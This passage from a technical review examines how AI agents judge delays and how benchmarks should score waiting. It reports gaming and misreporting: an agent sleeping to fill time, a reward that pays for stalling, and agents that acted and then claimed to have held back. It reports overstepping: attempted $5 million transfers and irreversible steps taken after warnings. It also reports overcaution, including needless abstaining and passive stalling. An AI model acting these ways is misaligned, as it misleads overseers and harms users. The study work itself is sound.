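A server agent has no countdown to when its new machines will be ready, but it has a record of when it ordered them. A designer could therefore include the age and size of each pending order in the state. If machines usually take four minutes, the agent can then learn to wait three more minutes when an order is a minute old. For future work, Watson and colleagues suggest a similar approach that gives the agent a memory, since the hidden part of many such tasks depends mainly on how much time has passed.

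If the task reward penalizes surplus machines and overload, as recommended earlier, placing a second order too early would lower J⁰, so the agent would learn to wait even without a penalty on decisions. Penalizing the number of decisions would only affect how often it checks while waiting. With random delays, checking early might be worthwhile in case the machines have arrived, and the agent would need to see enough fast and slow deliveries in training to learn this.

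Finally, the agent needs some way to respond if a server fails during a wait. *Select before Act* (2025) finds that methods that reconsider at every step are more flexible in emergencies than methods that fix the number of repeats in advance. But reconsidering at every step gives up the savings that Watson and colleagues seek. A designer could instead let ordinary monitoring software watch for failures and end the wait early when it detects one. The agent should train with these interruptions, because a long wait is much less risky when the software can end it.

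## Helping language-model agents wait the right length of time

The kitchen agents in the last section learned from millions of practice steps and could see how much cooking time was left. A language-model agent usually has neither advantage, but its training text contains a lot of information about how long things take. It may be able to predict that restarting a database takes longer than changing a setting before it has tried either. To wait the right length of time, it also needs the current time, the start times of its pending actions, and a tool that lets time pass.

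### Telling the time

A language model has no clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that a model in a conversation alternates between generating text and waiting for input. It doesn't run while it waits, so it can't tell four minutes from four days unless the next input contains a time or some other clue. While generating text, it could estimate the elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced, but the estimate would also require its generation speed, which depends on the hardware.

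Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families how long each of 68 tasks would take them. Their estimates were four to seven times too long, and they predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. On tasks with several steps, the estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. A server agent with this fault might write a short report while its machines start, assume that four minutes have passed, and check the machines again when only 40 seconds have passed.

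Newer agents forecast their own running times more accurately, but are still far off. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, on 222 tasks that ranged from exam questions to research projects. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable, 6 for Sol and 10 for Astra. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 3.8 for Sol and 2.9 for Astra.

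The agents were much better at saying how long a finished run had taken, apparently because they read the time from their logs rather than sensing it. With the full record of the run, Sol's typical error was about 7 percent. After the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' typical estimates were wrong by a factor of about 2.6.

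In the main experiment, the agents had to work on each task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Every agent could check a clock. The researchers gave each task three times, usually with the longest request 16 times the shortest:

| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which it missed | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
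| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

The differences came mostly from the models. When the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, Astra still followed the requests much more closely. A clock helps only if the agent checks it in time. On one question with a limit of 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

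An agent can keep to a requested time without waiting well. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work and then slept to fill the time, with no result to wait for. In another 74 runs, it went back over earlier work instead. The instruction to work for the full period may have encouraged the sleeping.

An agent may also know how much time has passed and still not act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents call a tool again when their information has become old. The researchers first gave the models timestamps, then also stated the elapsed time, such as "2 minutes passed". Stating the elapsed time made no difference for most models and improved the others' decisions by at most 1 to 4 percent, so the main problem can't have been subtracting one time from another.

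A designer can therefore have the software do more of the reasoning. For example, it can give the server agent a line such as "8 servers ordered 3 minutes ago, usual delay 4 minutes, longest so far 9", so that the agent can compare the current wait with past delays without having to interpret a timestamp. Having the ordering tool subtract pending orders from the shortage is the same approach.

### Estimating how long a command takes

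*Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can estimate a command's usual delay from its wording and then improve their estimates with experience. The agents ran simulated commands for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. The delays varied around an average of 35 seconds for updating a program, 45 for restarting a service, and 55 for adding machines to a cluster.

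Each episode began with a command already running. The agent could sleep for a number of seconds of its choice or check the status, which was either "pending" or "done". The researchers scored each episode with

score = (number of checks) × e^((time of the last check − true finishing time) / true finishing time),

where e is about 2.718 and a lower score is better. A perfect wait scores 1. For a job that takes 40 seconds, the formula gives:

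| What the agent does | Checks | Seconds late | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks once, at 40 seconds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Checks once, at 60 seconds | 1 | 20 | 1.65 |
| Checks twice, the second time at 40 seconds | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Checks once, at 80 seconds | 1 | 40 | 2.72 |
| Checks four times, the last time at 40 seconds | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The agent that checks four times learns the result as soon as it is ready but gets the worst score. An agent that checks only once could wait until about 95 seconds and still score better. This scoring makes sense when each check uses a lot of resources and the result isn't urgent, but it would be the wrong trade-off for an overloaded website.

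One study compared four models over the first 12 episodes. The models' weights didn't change, but the prompt listed the command, sleep time and number of checks from earlier episodes. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them. GPT-5.1 chose fairly accurate waits from the start and improved little.

The fourth model, Qwen3-Next, always slept for 60 seconds. Its scores were competitive because 60 seconds was long enough for all three commands without being far too long for any of them. If each command takes exactly its average time, always sleeping for 60 seconds scores 2.04, 1.40 and 1.10, or 1.51 on average. An agent that had learned to wait five seconds longer than each command's average would score 1.12. The difference would be much larger with delays of 30 seconds and ten minutes, so a test of whether agents can learn how long to wait needs delays that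 are further apart.

The prompt also gave the agent a strategy, which was to start with a long guess and, once it reliably needed only one check, shorten the wait by perhaps 10 to 20 percent at a time. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow a procedure for adjusting a wait, but not that they would come up with one themselves. She and her colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reinforcement learning as a next step.

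A longer run with a fifth model, Kimi K2, shows how the procedure can go wrong. Kimi first guessed 60 seconds for adding machines, 90 for a restart and 120 for an update. The true averages were 55, 45 and 35 seconds, the reverse of the order Kimi guessed. For each guess Kimi gave a plausible explanation, which She and colleagues present as evidence that the model can reason about delays from the meaning of a command.

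Over the next episodes, Kimi cut its wait for a restart from 90 seconds to 45. The system hadn't changed, but in episode 24 Kimi concluded that it had become faster and chose 40 seconds. The falling numbers in the record were Kimi's own waits. If restart times follow the distribution the researchers describe, 40 seconds is too short about two-thirds of the time.

Kimi could make this mistake because the record didn't include when each job finished. A successful check at 60 seconds shows only that the job took 60 seconds or less. To find out how much less, the agent has to keep shortening its wait until it checks too early. Many real systems log finish times, and a designer can pass these to the agent so that it doesn't have to search.

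With finishing times, the agent can also take account of how much the delay varies. Suppose the last ten servers took 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9 minutes to start. The agent picks a time for its first check and then checks every minute until the server is ready. The last two columns add the average cost of checking to the average delay after the server is ready:

| First check after | Average checks | Average minutes late | Total if a check costs as much as half a minute of delay | Total if it costs as much as 5 minutes |
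|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| 5 minutes | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.45 | 9.1 |
| 7 minutes | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 9 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

The right wait is 4 minutes when each check uses few resources and 7 minutes when it uses many, although the average delay is 5.1 minutes in both cases. A short script can do this calculation instead of the model.

The model's knowledge is more useful for commands with no record yet. She and colleagues point out that the same command can download a small software package or a huge one, so an average over past downloads predicts neither well. A language model can use the package's name or look up its size. This is a good argument for involving the model, but the experiment didn't test it because it repeated three fixed commands.

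The model's own thinking also takes up part of the delay. She and colleagues found that a model sometimes issued its sleep command almost immediately and sometimes reasoned for so long that the job finished before the model went to sleep. They left it to the models to account for this. A simpler remedy is a tool that sleeps until a given time of day, such as 14:04, because the time spent thinking is then automatically subtracted from the wait.

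### Training with a time limit

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to take time into account. They gave it a time limit in seconds that covered both generating text and running tools. On exam questions, the model could call a timer. In text adventure games and machine-learning tasks, it also had to allow for slow tools.

Their method, Timely-RL, gives the following reward, where t is the time the model used and T is the limit:

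- If t is greater than T, the reward is 0.
- If the model is on time but wrong, it gets a small fixed reward f.
- If it is on time and earns a positive task reward r, it gets f + r + λ sin(πt / 2T), where λ sets the weight of the last term.

The last term rewards the model for using more of its time limit. The sine is 0.38 if the model uses a quarter of the limit, 0.71 for half, 0.99 for nine tenths and 1 for all of it. The curve is nearly flat near the deadline, so small differences in timing there hardly change the reward.

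This is meant to encourage longer reasoning when there is time for it, but the term increases even if the extra time achieves nothing. A model that already has the answer could get a higher reward by stalling, much as Astra did when it slept through the rest of its time. The trained model didn't always stall. In one example, it solved a geometry problem in 1.36 of the 5.31 seconds allowed.

Rewarding an agent for using more of its time limit would be a mistake when the agent is waiting for results. If new servers are ready 4 minutes into a 10-minute limit, the agent should continue immediately, but it would earn more reward by using all 10 minutes. A designer should instead penalize the time between the result's arrival and the agent's response.

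Ma and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. It first learned to imitate about a million solutions that a larger model had written with a timer, along with traces of the games, and then trained with Timely-RL. The researchers multiplied the generation time they reported to the model by a factor, to simulate faster and slower computers. They then gave the model three quarters of the time that questions normally took and counted how often it finished:

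| Training | AIME (contest mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then Timely-RL | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Timely-RL added two more correct answers on AIME, assuming the test had 30 questions, as the percentages suggest. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a time limit undid much of what the model had learned, so a designer who trains an agent to track time should probably keep a time limit in all its later training.

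The trained model also reasoned for longer when it had more time, which the untrained Qwen models hardly did. It scored well on the adventure games too, but all four test games were among the 16 it had trained on, so those scores don't show how it would do in an unfamiliar game.

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues varied how long each move in a game took. With no delay and a time limit of 50 to 120 seconds, a model with 8 billion parameters beat models with 14 and 32 billion in the game Detective because it was faster, so it could make more moves. When each move took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games.

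The reversal follows from how many moves each model has time to make. Suppose a small model needs 2 seconds to choose a move and a large one needs 8. If the game responds instantly, the small model makes 300 moves in ten minutes and the large one makes 75. If every response takes 50 seconds, they make 11 and 10. When responses are slow, an agent loses few moves by thinking carefully before each one.

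None of this required the model to decide whether to wait, because each tool returned its result before the model could continue. Timely-RL trains an agent to finish before a deadline. A server agent could use that skill, but it would still have to learn not to place a second order while the first is pending.

### Working during the delay

Like the agent in the coffee task, a language-model agent can often do other work while it waits for a result. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill in a simulated kitchen. To make a burger quickly, the agent should put the patty on the stove first and cut the lettuce while the patty cooks. If it cuts the lettuce first, it will have nothing to do during the cooking time.

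Researchers gave language models 100 problems without delays and 100 in which food had to cook or a pot had to fill. An agent failed if it took more than 1.5 times the smallest possible number of steps. GPT-4o, the best model, solved 47 problems without delays and 11 with them. It used the fewest possible steps in 26 of the 47 solutions without delays, but in only one of the 11 with delays. The agent wasted some steps by waiting while food cooked instead of doing other work.

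Agents that started the slow jobs first succeeded in 16 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the others. This fits the idea that good ordering saves steps, but the researchers didn't assign the order, so the agents that planned well may have been better at the task in other ways.

Most of the failures had little to do with timing. In 53 percent of the failed runs with delays, the agent failed mainly because it broke the rule of one item per workplace, for example by using a cutting board with something already on it. The problems that included delays also used more kinds of equipment, which gave the agent more chances to break the rule. In a follow-up with more detailed instructions, some agents assumed that meat on a stove was already cooked. A server agent makes the same mistake if it treats machines it has ordered as already running.

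Newer models also confuse pending actions with finished ones. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models two or three unrelated jobs at once, with tools that returned results late. After a call, the model received notice that the result wasn't available yet. It could then move to another job, but the next call in the same job often depended on the missing result.

The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 67 percent of the individual jobs and finished every job in 38 percent of the sets. GPT-5 finished 31 percent of the sets. Weaker models often made the next call in the same job without waiting for the late result, and sometimes invented the values it should have supplied. A server agent that did this might direct customers to the address of a machine that didn't exist yet.

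Some of the small models switched jobs often but still scored badly, because they lost track of which results they were waiting for. Shi and colleagues found that the better models switched when they reached a step that needed a missing result, and came back when it arrived. A designer can support this by keeping a list, outside the model's own notes, of pending calls and the jobs that depend on them.

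The software that runs the agent must also let the agent keep working while a tool runs. According to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), a common programming interface for language models requires a reply to every tool call before the conversation can continue. The software can meet this requirement by sending the model a temporary reply that the job is still running and the result will come later. The model can then do other work, and the software adds the real result to the conversation when it arrives.

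The alternative is to provide one tool that starts the job and another that reports its status. This takes more work to build, and the agent has to decide when and how often to check the status.

### Sleeping or waiting for a condition

SentinelBench, from Microsoft Research, measures how much the choice of waiting tool matters. Maldaner and colleagues built ten imitation websites, including an email service, a stock-trading site and a music service, that follow a script regardless of what the agent does. There are 100 tasks, each lasting up to ten minutes. In 38, the agent only has to watch for an event, such as a share price reaching $520, and report it. In another 42, it must also act, for example by opening new messages to look for an attachment or by liking a song whose lyrics mention a subway.

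In the remaining 20 tasks, the awaited event never happens. One asks the agent to like a song that mentions tangerines, but no such song appears. The agent passes if it hasn't reported success by the end. Without these tasks, an agent could pass many of the others by announcing shortly before the end that the event had happened.

The researchers gave each of three models two versions of the same browsing software. One version had a sleep tool, which pauses the agent for a number of seconds. The other had a tool called wait_for, which takes a condition in plain language and a maximum time, such as "a new email to arrive" and 300 seconds. These are the pass rates:

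| Model and tool | All tasks | Event never comes | Watch and report | Watch and do something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, condition | 75% | 95% | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | 70% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, condition | 48% | 95% | 63% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | 100% | 53% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, condition | 48% | 95% | 50% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 49% | 95% | 39% | 36% |

Waiting for a condition helped every model on tasks that only required watching, but made every model worse on tasks that also required action. This is probably because the tool watches a single page. If the agent has to open a message to see its attachment, the page may show that a message has arrived but not that it is the right one.

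The difference in cost was larger. Maldaner and colleagues report that the median cost per task for GPT-5.4 was $1.17 with sleep and $0.23 with a condition. For GPT-4o the costs were $0.29 and $0.13, and for Qwen about $0.02 and $0.01. The agents used the sleep tool badly, often sleeping for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time or not at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with sleep, compared with 6 with a condition.

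Frequent checks use more and more tokens as a task goes on if the software sends the whole conversation to the model each time. Suppose each check adds 1,000 tokens. The first call processes 1,000 tokens and the fortieth processes 40,000, for a total of 820,000 across all forty calls. Forty separate calls of 1,000 tokens each would process only 40,000 in total. Storing the earlier part of the conversation can reduce the cost of resending it, but the model still has to find the relevant information among dozens of nearly identical readings.

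Sleeping didn't consistently make the agents faster either. The median time from the event to the end of a successful task was 42 seconds for GPT-5.4 with sleep and 52 with a condition. For GPT-4o it was 49 seconds with sleep and 23 with a condition, and for Qwen it was 124 with sleep and 60 with a condition.

In the 20 tasks where nothing happened, GPT-5.4 failed six with the sleep tool and one with the condition tool. The logs show that it sometimes told the user it hadn't found the event, which ended the task. It waited much more reliably when the software monitored for the event and returned control only when there was something to decide or time ran out.

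Maldaner and colleagues then slowed the scripts down so that GPT-5.4 had to watch for up to 40 minutes:

| GPT-5.4 | Condition | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, up to 10 minutes | 75 | 68 |
| Tasks passed, up to 40 minutes | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost, up to 10 minutes | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median cost, up to 40 minutes | $0.48 | $4.65 |

The most expensive task cost $31.15 with sleep and $10.59 with a condition. Most failures with sleep came from the agent giving up too early. With a condition, the agent was slightly more likely to miss the event and keep watching until the end.

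The sleep tool might have done better with instructions on how to use it. An agent that slept for two minutes at a time would check about 20 times in 40 minutes and see an event one minute late on average. The experiment compares the tools as these models used them, so part of the difference comes from the models' choice of very short sleeps.

### How the conditional wait works

The tool needs no new training. When the agent calls it with a condition and a maximum time, the software does the following:

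1. It saves the text of the current page.
2. Every second, it reads the page again and finds the parts that differ from the saved text. It ignores changes that it has already shown to the model.
3. If there are new changes, it sends them to the language model and asks whether they meet the condition. After the first such question, it leaves at least 20 seconds before the next, then 40, then 60.
4. If the answer is yes, it returns control to the agent with an explanation. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.
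5. It reloads the page after 3 minutes, again after another 6, and then every 8, in case the page doesn't update by itself.
6. When the maximum time is up, it reloads the page once more, asks about all the changes together and returns the answer.

The tool doesn't call the model while nothing changes, so a long wait requires few calls. On a page that changes constantly, the pauses between calls limit it to about one a minute.

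With these steps, the tool can notice an event late or miss it. On a page that needs reloading, it can take up to eight minutes to notice a change. If an event happens after the agent's last look but before step 1, it becomes part of the saved text, so the tool doesn't count it as a change. For a condition such as "at least 8 issues are open", a designer could prevent this by having the tool first test the condition on the full page. The tool can also miss a condition that holds only briefly between two questions. Maldaner and colleagues mostly used events that leave a lasting trace, and name short-lived ones, such as a dip in a share price, as a subject for later tests.

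Similar tools exist for tasks outside a browser. Claude Code has one that watches files, logs and running scripts. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment that replays weeks of events, lets agents write their own watcher programs, which can call the agent's tools and then hand control back with a result. These programs suit conditions that code can test exactly, such as "at least 8 new servers are running", because the check then uses no language model.

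A conditional wait also removes much of the need to estimate the delay. The server agent doesn't have to know whether its machines will take three minutes or seven if the tool wakes it when they are ready. It still needs an estimate to set a time limit. If servers have never taken more than nine minutes, the agent might wait for "all 8 servers are running, or one has failed, or traffic has risen by a fifth", with a limit of ten minutes. The second and third conditions keep the agent from sleeping through a failure or a surge in traffic.

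The agent must recognize that a result is pending, decide that the result is worth waiting for, and pick the right page, condition and time limit. Using the tool doesn't train the agent to do any of this. If the agent never calls the tool, it will still order twice. The tool also wouldn't help the coding agents in FixedBench, because their bugs were already fixed and they had nothing to wait for.

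Using the tool also does not change the model. GPT-5.4 had the same weights in both versions of the software, and it went back to short sleeps and early reports when it had only the sleep tool. A designer who controls the software may not mind, because the finished system waits well enough. But an agent that moves between systems will sometimes have only a sleep command, and will then depend on its training.

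SentinelBench could provide that training, but Maldaner and colleagues say it would first need many more tasks and a way to shorten the waits. The Gaia2 environment jumps to the next event when an agent sleeps. Skipping ahead is harder with a real web browser, which uses the actual time to check security certificates, run animations and display labels such as "posted 5 minutes ago". All of these would have to follow the simulated clock. Tasks in which the agent uses the website's programming interface avoid most of this problem, so they are an easier place to begin.

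## Judging whether the agent waits well

If the server agent orders fewer extra machines after training, it may have learned when to wait, or it may just order less whatever the situation. To find out which, the designer has to test the agent on cases where it should order as well as cases where it should wait, as in the tests for action bias.

Even then, accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the agent checks the load once a minute for half an hour and should order at two of those checks. A program that never orders makes the right choice at 28 of the 30 checks, or 93 percent. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns more generally that when action is rarely needed, an agent can score well by always staying silent. *ProEvent* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that offer help unasked, instead reports needless and missed actions separately, each as a share of the steps where the agent could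 make that mistake. On these measures, the program that never orders would score a perfect 0 percent for needless actions but 100 percent for missed ones.

Many agent tests have the opposite fault. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure* that both training rewards and test scores treat going ahead as the correct default, even when the agent lacks the information or permission to do so.

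Counting how often an agent acts doesn't show whether it waits well either. In *HALO* (2026), people judged whether assistants had been right to step in or stay out. One Qwen model stepped in 27 percentage points more often than another, and its choices were acceptable 14 points more often. One Gemini model also stepped in more often than another, by a similar margin, but its choices were acceptable 15 points less often.

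### Testing in pairs

AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which can be in the request, the data or the tools. For example, one version might ask the agent to email a named patient's record, and the other might leave out the name, so the agent should ask which patient.

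An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets one version of every pair wrong, so it scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability p gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent.

The 17 models scored between 33.0 and 59.5 percent. The two best were practically tied, but had different weaknesses:

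| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

A model that carried out one version of a task correctly was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain on the other (average correlation −0.10). Open-weight and closed models acted correctly about equally often (81 and 80 percent), but closed models abstained correctly more often (62 percent, compared with 53). The measure of ability here is narrow, because Liu and colleagues checked whether the agent took the required actions, not how well it did the whole job.

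To separate better judgment from general reluctance, they borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is how often the agent holds off when it should, and F is how often it holds off when it should act. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling when to hold off from when to act. A positive c means it leans towards acting, and a negative c means it leans towards holding off.

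Suppose a designer trains the server agent in two different ways:

| Server agent | Holds off when it should | Holds off when it should order | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| After training A | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| After training B | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Training A and training B look equally successful on cases where the agent should wait, even though B has taught the agent when to wait and A has only made it reluctant to act.

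Liu and colleagues saw both effects when they added strict instructions about restraint. Gemini 3 Flash had leaned heavily towards acting. Its score on pairs rose from 40 to 63 percent, and its d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90. Claude Opus 4.7 had no such leaning. It abstained correctly more often, but it acted correctly on only 56 percent of the tasks that called for action, down from 76. Its score on pairs fell from 59 to 51 percent, and its d′ hardly changed.

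Some agents took an irreversible step before they noticed the reason not to, as seven models did in the flight example from the first section. In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those that required restraint, the agent took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have held back.

Most failures, however, came after the agent had seen the warning sign. For tasks where the sign appeared only in a tool's output, Liu and colleagues identified when each agent could first have seen it. In 74 percent of the failed runs, the agent saw the sign and went on anyway. In 23 percent it never uncovered the sign, and in 3 percent it acted before the sign was visible. A test of waiting should also record when the sign first becomes visible, because these failures need different remedies. An agent that never looks at the result needs to check it, but checking more often won't help an agent that ignores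 what it finds.

### Adding time to the pairs

AgentAbstain can't test waiting because its environments change only through the agent's own tool calls, so nothing changes while the agent waits. It also rewards abstaining rather than postponing. Liu and colleagues suggest environments that change on their own as future work.

A designer can extend the pairs into families of runs that begin identically and then diverge. In the following family, the agent orders 8 machines at minute 0 because the website is 8 short. New machines usually arrive in four minutes and have never taken more than nine.

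| Case | What happens to the 8 machines | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Early | They appear at minute 2, but the site is still 4 short | Order 4 at minute 2 |
| On time | They appear at minute 4 and end the shortage | Order nothing |
| Late | They appear at minute 8 and end the shortage | Order nothing |
| Never | They don't appear | Order 8 more at minute 9 |

The readings are the same in every case until minute 2, so any difference in behavior before then is due to chance. An agent could do well by trusting every order forever if there were no "never" case, or by giving up on an order after five minutes if there were no "late" case.

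If results arrive at fixed times, a fast agent and a slow one will be at different points in their work when the same result comes in. *Async-RBench* (2026), which tests agents that delegate work to helper agents, avoids this by releasing each result when the task reaches a specified state. For each result, the designers specify in advance what the agent must change, leave alone, avoid and check again. All nine agents tested completed fewer tasks when results came in separately than when they came in batches. They coped worst with duplicate reports and failed helpers. The server test could include a case where the monitoring reports the same 8 machines twice, to see whether the agent counts them as 16.

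Some delays should also be unlike any in training. If the agent trained with delays of two to nine minutes, the test might include delays of 30 seconds and an hour, with recent start-up times in the log so that the agent can estimate the current delay.

The agent also shouldn't know when the test ends. In SentinelBench, Maldaner and colleagues drew the time of each event uniformly at random from between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. If every task had an event to report, an agent could report success after nine and a half minutes without looking and be right about 95 percent of the time. The tasks without an event, described in the last section, catch such an agent. Stopping each run at a random time also works. If the task has its own deadline, the agent should still see it, as in training, but the designer can set that deadline well after the last event and stop the run earlier, at an unannounced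 time.

### What to measure

The test needs four measures:

- *Outcome*: whether the run ends in the right state, which here means with the right number of servers.

- *Needless actions*: actions that the evidence available at the time didn't justify.

- *Lateness*: the time between the moment the agent could first have known that it should act and the moment it acted. If it never acts, the count runs to the end of the test.

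- *Cost of checking*: the number of checks, or the tokens or dollars they use.

Three agents go through the four cases, and each case stops at minute 20. The hasty agent checks after one minute, sees a high load and orders 8 more machines. The passive agent checks every minute until the shortage ends or the run stops, and never orders again. The well-timed agent checks at minute 4 and then every two minutes. It waits to order again until it has seen the new machines' effect or the nine minutes have passed. The last column counts checks up to the second order, the end of the shortage or the end of the run, whichever comes first.

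| Agent | Right number of servers | Needless orders | Average lateness when an order was due | Average checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1 of 4 | 4 | None, always too early | 1 |
| Passive | 2 of 4 | 0 | 14.5 minutes | 13 |
| Well-timed | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.5 minutes | 2.25 |

The hasty agent makes the fewest checks, and the passive agent places no needless orders. Either could look best to a designer who measured only one of these counts.

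The hasty agent succeeded only in the "never" case, and only by luck. Its second order replaced the failed one, but at minute 1 it couldn't have known that a replacement was needed. Liu and colleagues describe a similar accident in which three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held less than $5,000. A designer should therefore count attempted orders as well as completed ones, since an agent hasn't waited if it tries to place a second order and is stopped only by its quota.

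Needless actions are best counted per hour, as *Proactive Service Agents* recommends, rather than per check. Suppose two agents each place three needless orders in half an hour, but one checks every ten seconds and the other every minute. The first was wrong at 1.7 percent of its checks and the second at 10 percent, although they did the same harm. The hourly rate is 6 for both. The paper also pairs each action with at most one event that called for it, so an agent that orders twice for one shortage gets credit for one order and a penalty for the other.

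It also helps to split lateness into the time before the agent sees the event and the time it then takes to act. Software that wakes the agent, such as the conditional wait or the screen watcher in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), can shorten the first, but won't help an agent that sees the event and then hesitates.

A score that ignores lateness encourages an agent to hesitate. *ProActor* (2026), a paper on assistants that schedule tasks before anyone asks, notes that an agent judged only on getting the details right may wait until it knows every detail, by which time its help may be worthless.

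### How passivity shows

Muppidi and colleagues warn that an agent can spend so long planning how long to plan that it stays passive, though they did not measure this risk. Suppose the server agent takes two minutes to work out whether a decision deserves one minute of thought or five. The load has changed by then, so it starts again. Muppidi and colleagues designed their own agents to avoid this problem. A small neural network chooses the planning time almost instantly, and a simple reflex policy keeps making moves while the planner runs.

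*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) reports that the same division of labor helps language models. In three games that continue while the model thinks, agents that combined quick reactions with slower planning did better under time pressure than agents limited to either.

Other passive agents announce that they are waiting. AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* covers five days in the AI Village, a project in which agents built on different language models share a group chat and operate computers. According to the page, Gemini posted the same message, that it was waiting for GPT-5, 11 times in 17 minutes. When another agent asked what it could do instead, Gemini answered that it had been stuck in a loop. Three days later it stayed silent for more than 175 minutes, which the page describes as a breakthrough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this account, and the page carries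 a warning that it may contain inaccuracies, so the numbers are worth checking against the original log.

Even if these figures are correct, they don't show whether the agent waited well. The 11 messages were a waste if nothing could speed GPT-5 up, and a sign of passivity if Gemini had other work it could do. Three hours of silence could likewise be excellent or terrible. Judging either requires knowing what Gemini was waiting for, when it arrived, and what else there was to do.

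A test also has to score silence carefully. In AgentAbstain, the agent withheld the action without explanation in 17.8 percent of the runs that called for restraint. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user learns nothing. If they had counted it as a success, Kimi K2.5's score on pairs would have risen from 34 to 58 percent. In a test of waiting, the designer can require the agent to name a time or a condition for checking again, and count a run that stops without one as a stall.

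Excluding runs that reach the turn limit can also hide passivity. AgentAbstain's main scores exclude 83 runs without a usable answer, 77 of which had run out of turns. This made little difference there, and the best model stays below 60 percent however these runs are counted. But a test of waiting should catch agents that poll until they run out of turns, so it should count those runs as failures.

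### Telling judgment from habit

Suppose a fourth agent always checks once, at minute 5, and orders whatever is still missing. If every delay in the test were four minutes, this agent would appear to account for the delay. With the four different cases, it orders 4 servers three minutes late in the "early" case, orders 8 unnecessary ones in the "late" case, and reorders too soon in the "never" case. It still ends up with the right number of servers in three of the four cases, more than either the hasty or the passive agent.

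A trained agent therefore has to beat an agent that always pauses for the best fixed time, not just one that never waits. Muppidi and colleagues compared planning times this way. In Pac-Man, their agent could plan for one to four frames before each planned move. The best fixed choice, three frames, scored 2,149 points, and the learned choice scored 2,370. In Tetris, the best fixed choice scored 27.6 and the learned choice scored 45.6. Choosing at random did much worse than any fixed choice, so the agent gained from planning longer at the right moments, not simply from varying its planning time.

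A designer can run a stricter version of that control by recording the trained agent's waits, shuffling them among the cases and replaying them, which keeps the average wait the same. If the results are just as good, the agent gained nothing by choosing which cases to wait longer on.

It also matters what the agent bases its wait on. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ask whether a model's estimates of running time depend on the task or are one general answer it gives for everything. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) describes a test called TicToc that changes only how long the user was away before the next message and keeps the rest of the conversation the same. For the server agent, the designer can change only the start-up times in the log and keep the load and the order the same. If the start-up times rise from 4 minutes to 16, an agent that uses the log will make its first check about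 12 minutes later.

Removing an input can also show whether the agent relies on it. When Muppidi and colleagues blanked out the time input in Pac-Man, the score fell by 30 percent, so the agent had been using it. In Snake the score rose slightly, which suggests that the agent was deciding from the state of the board.

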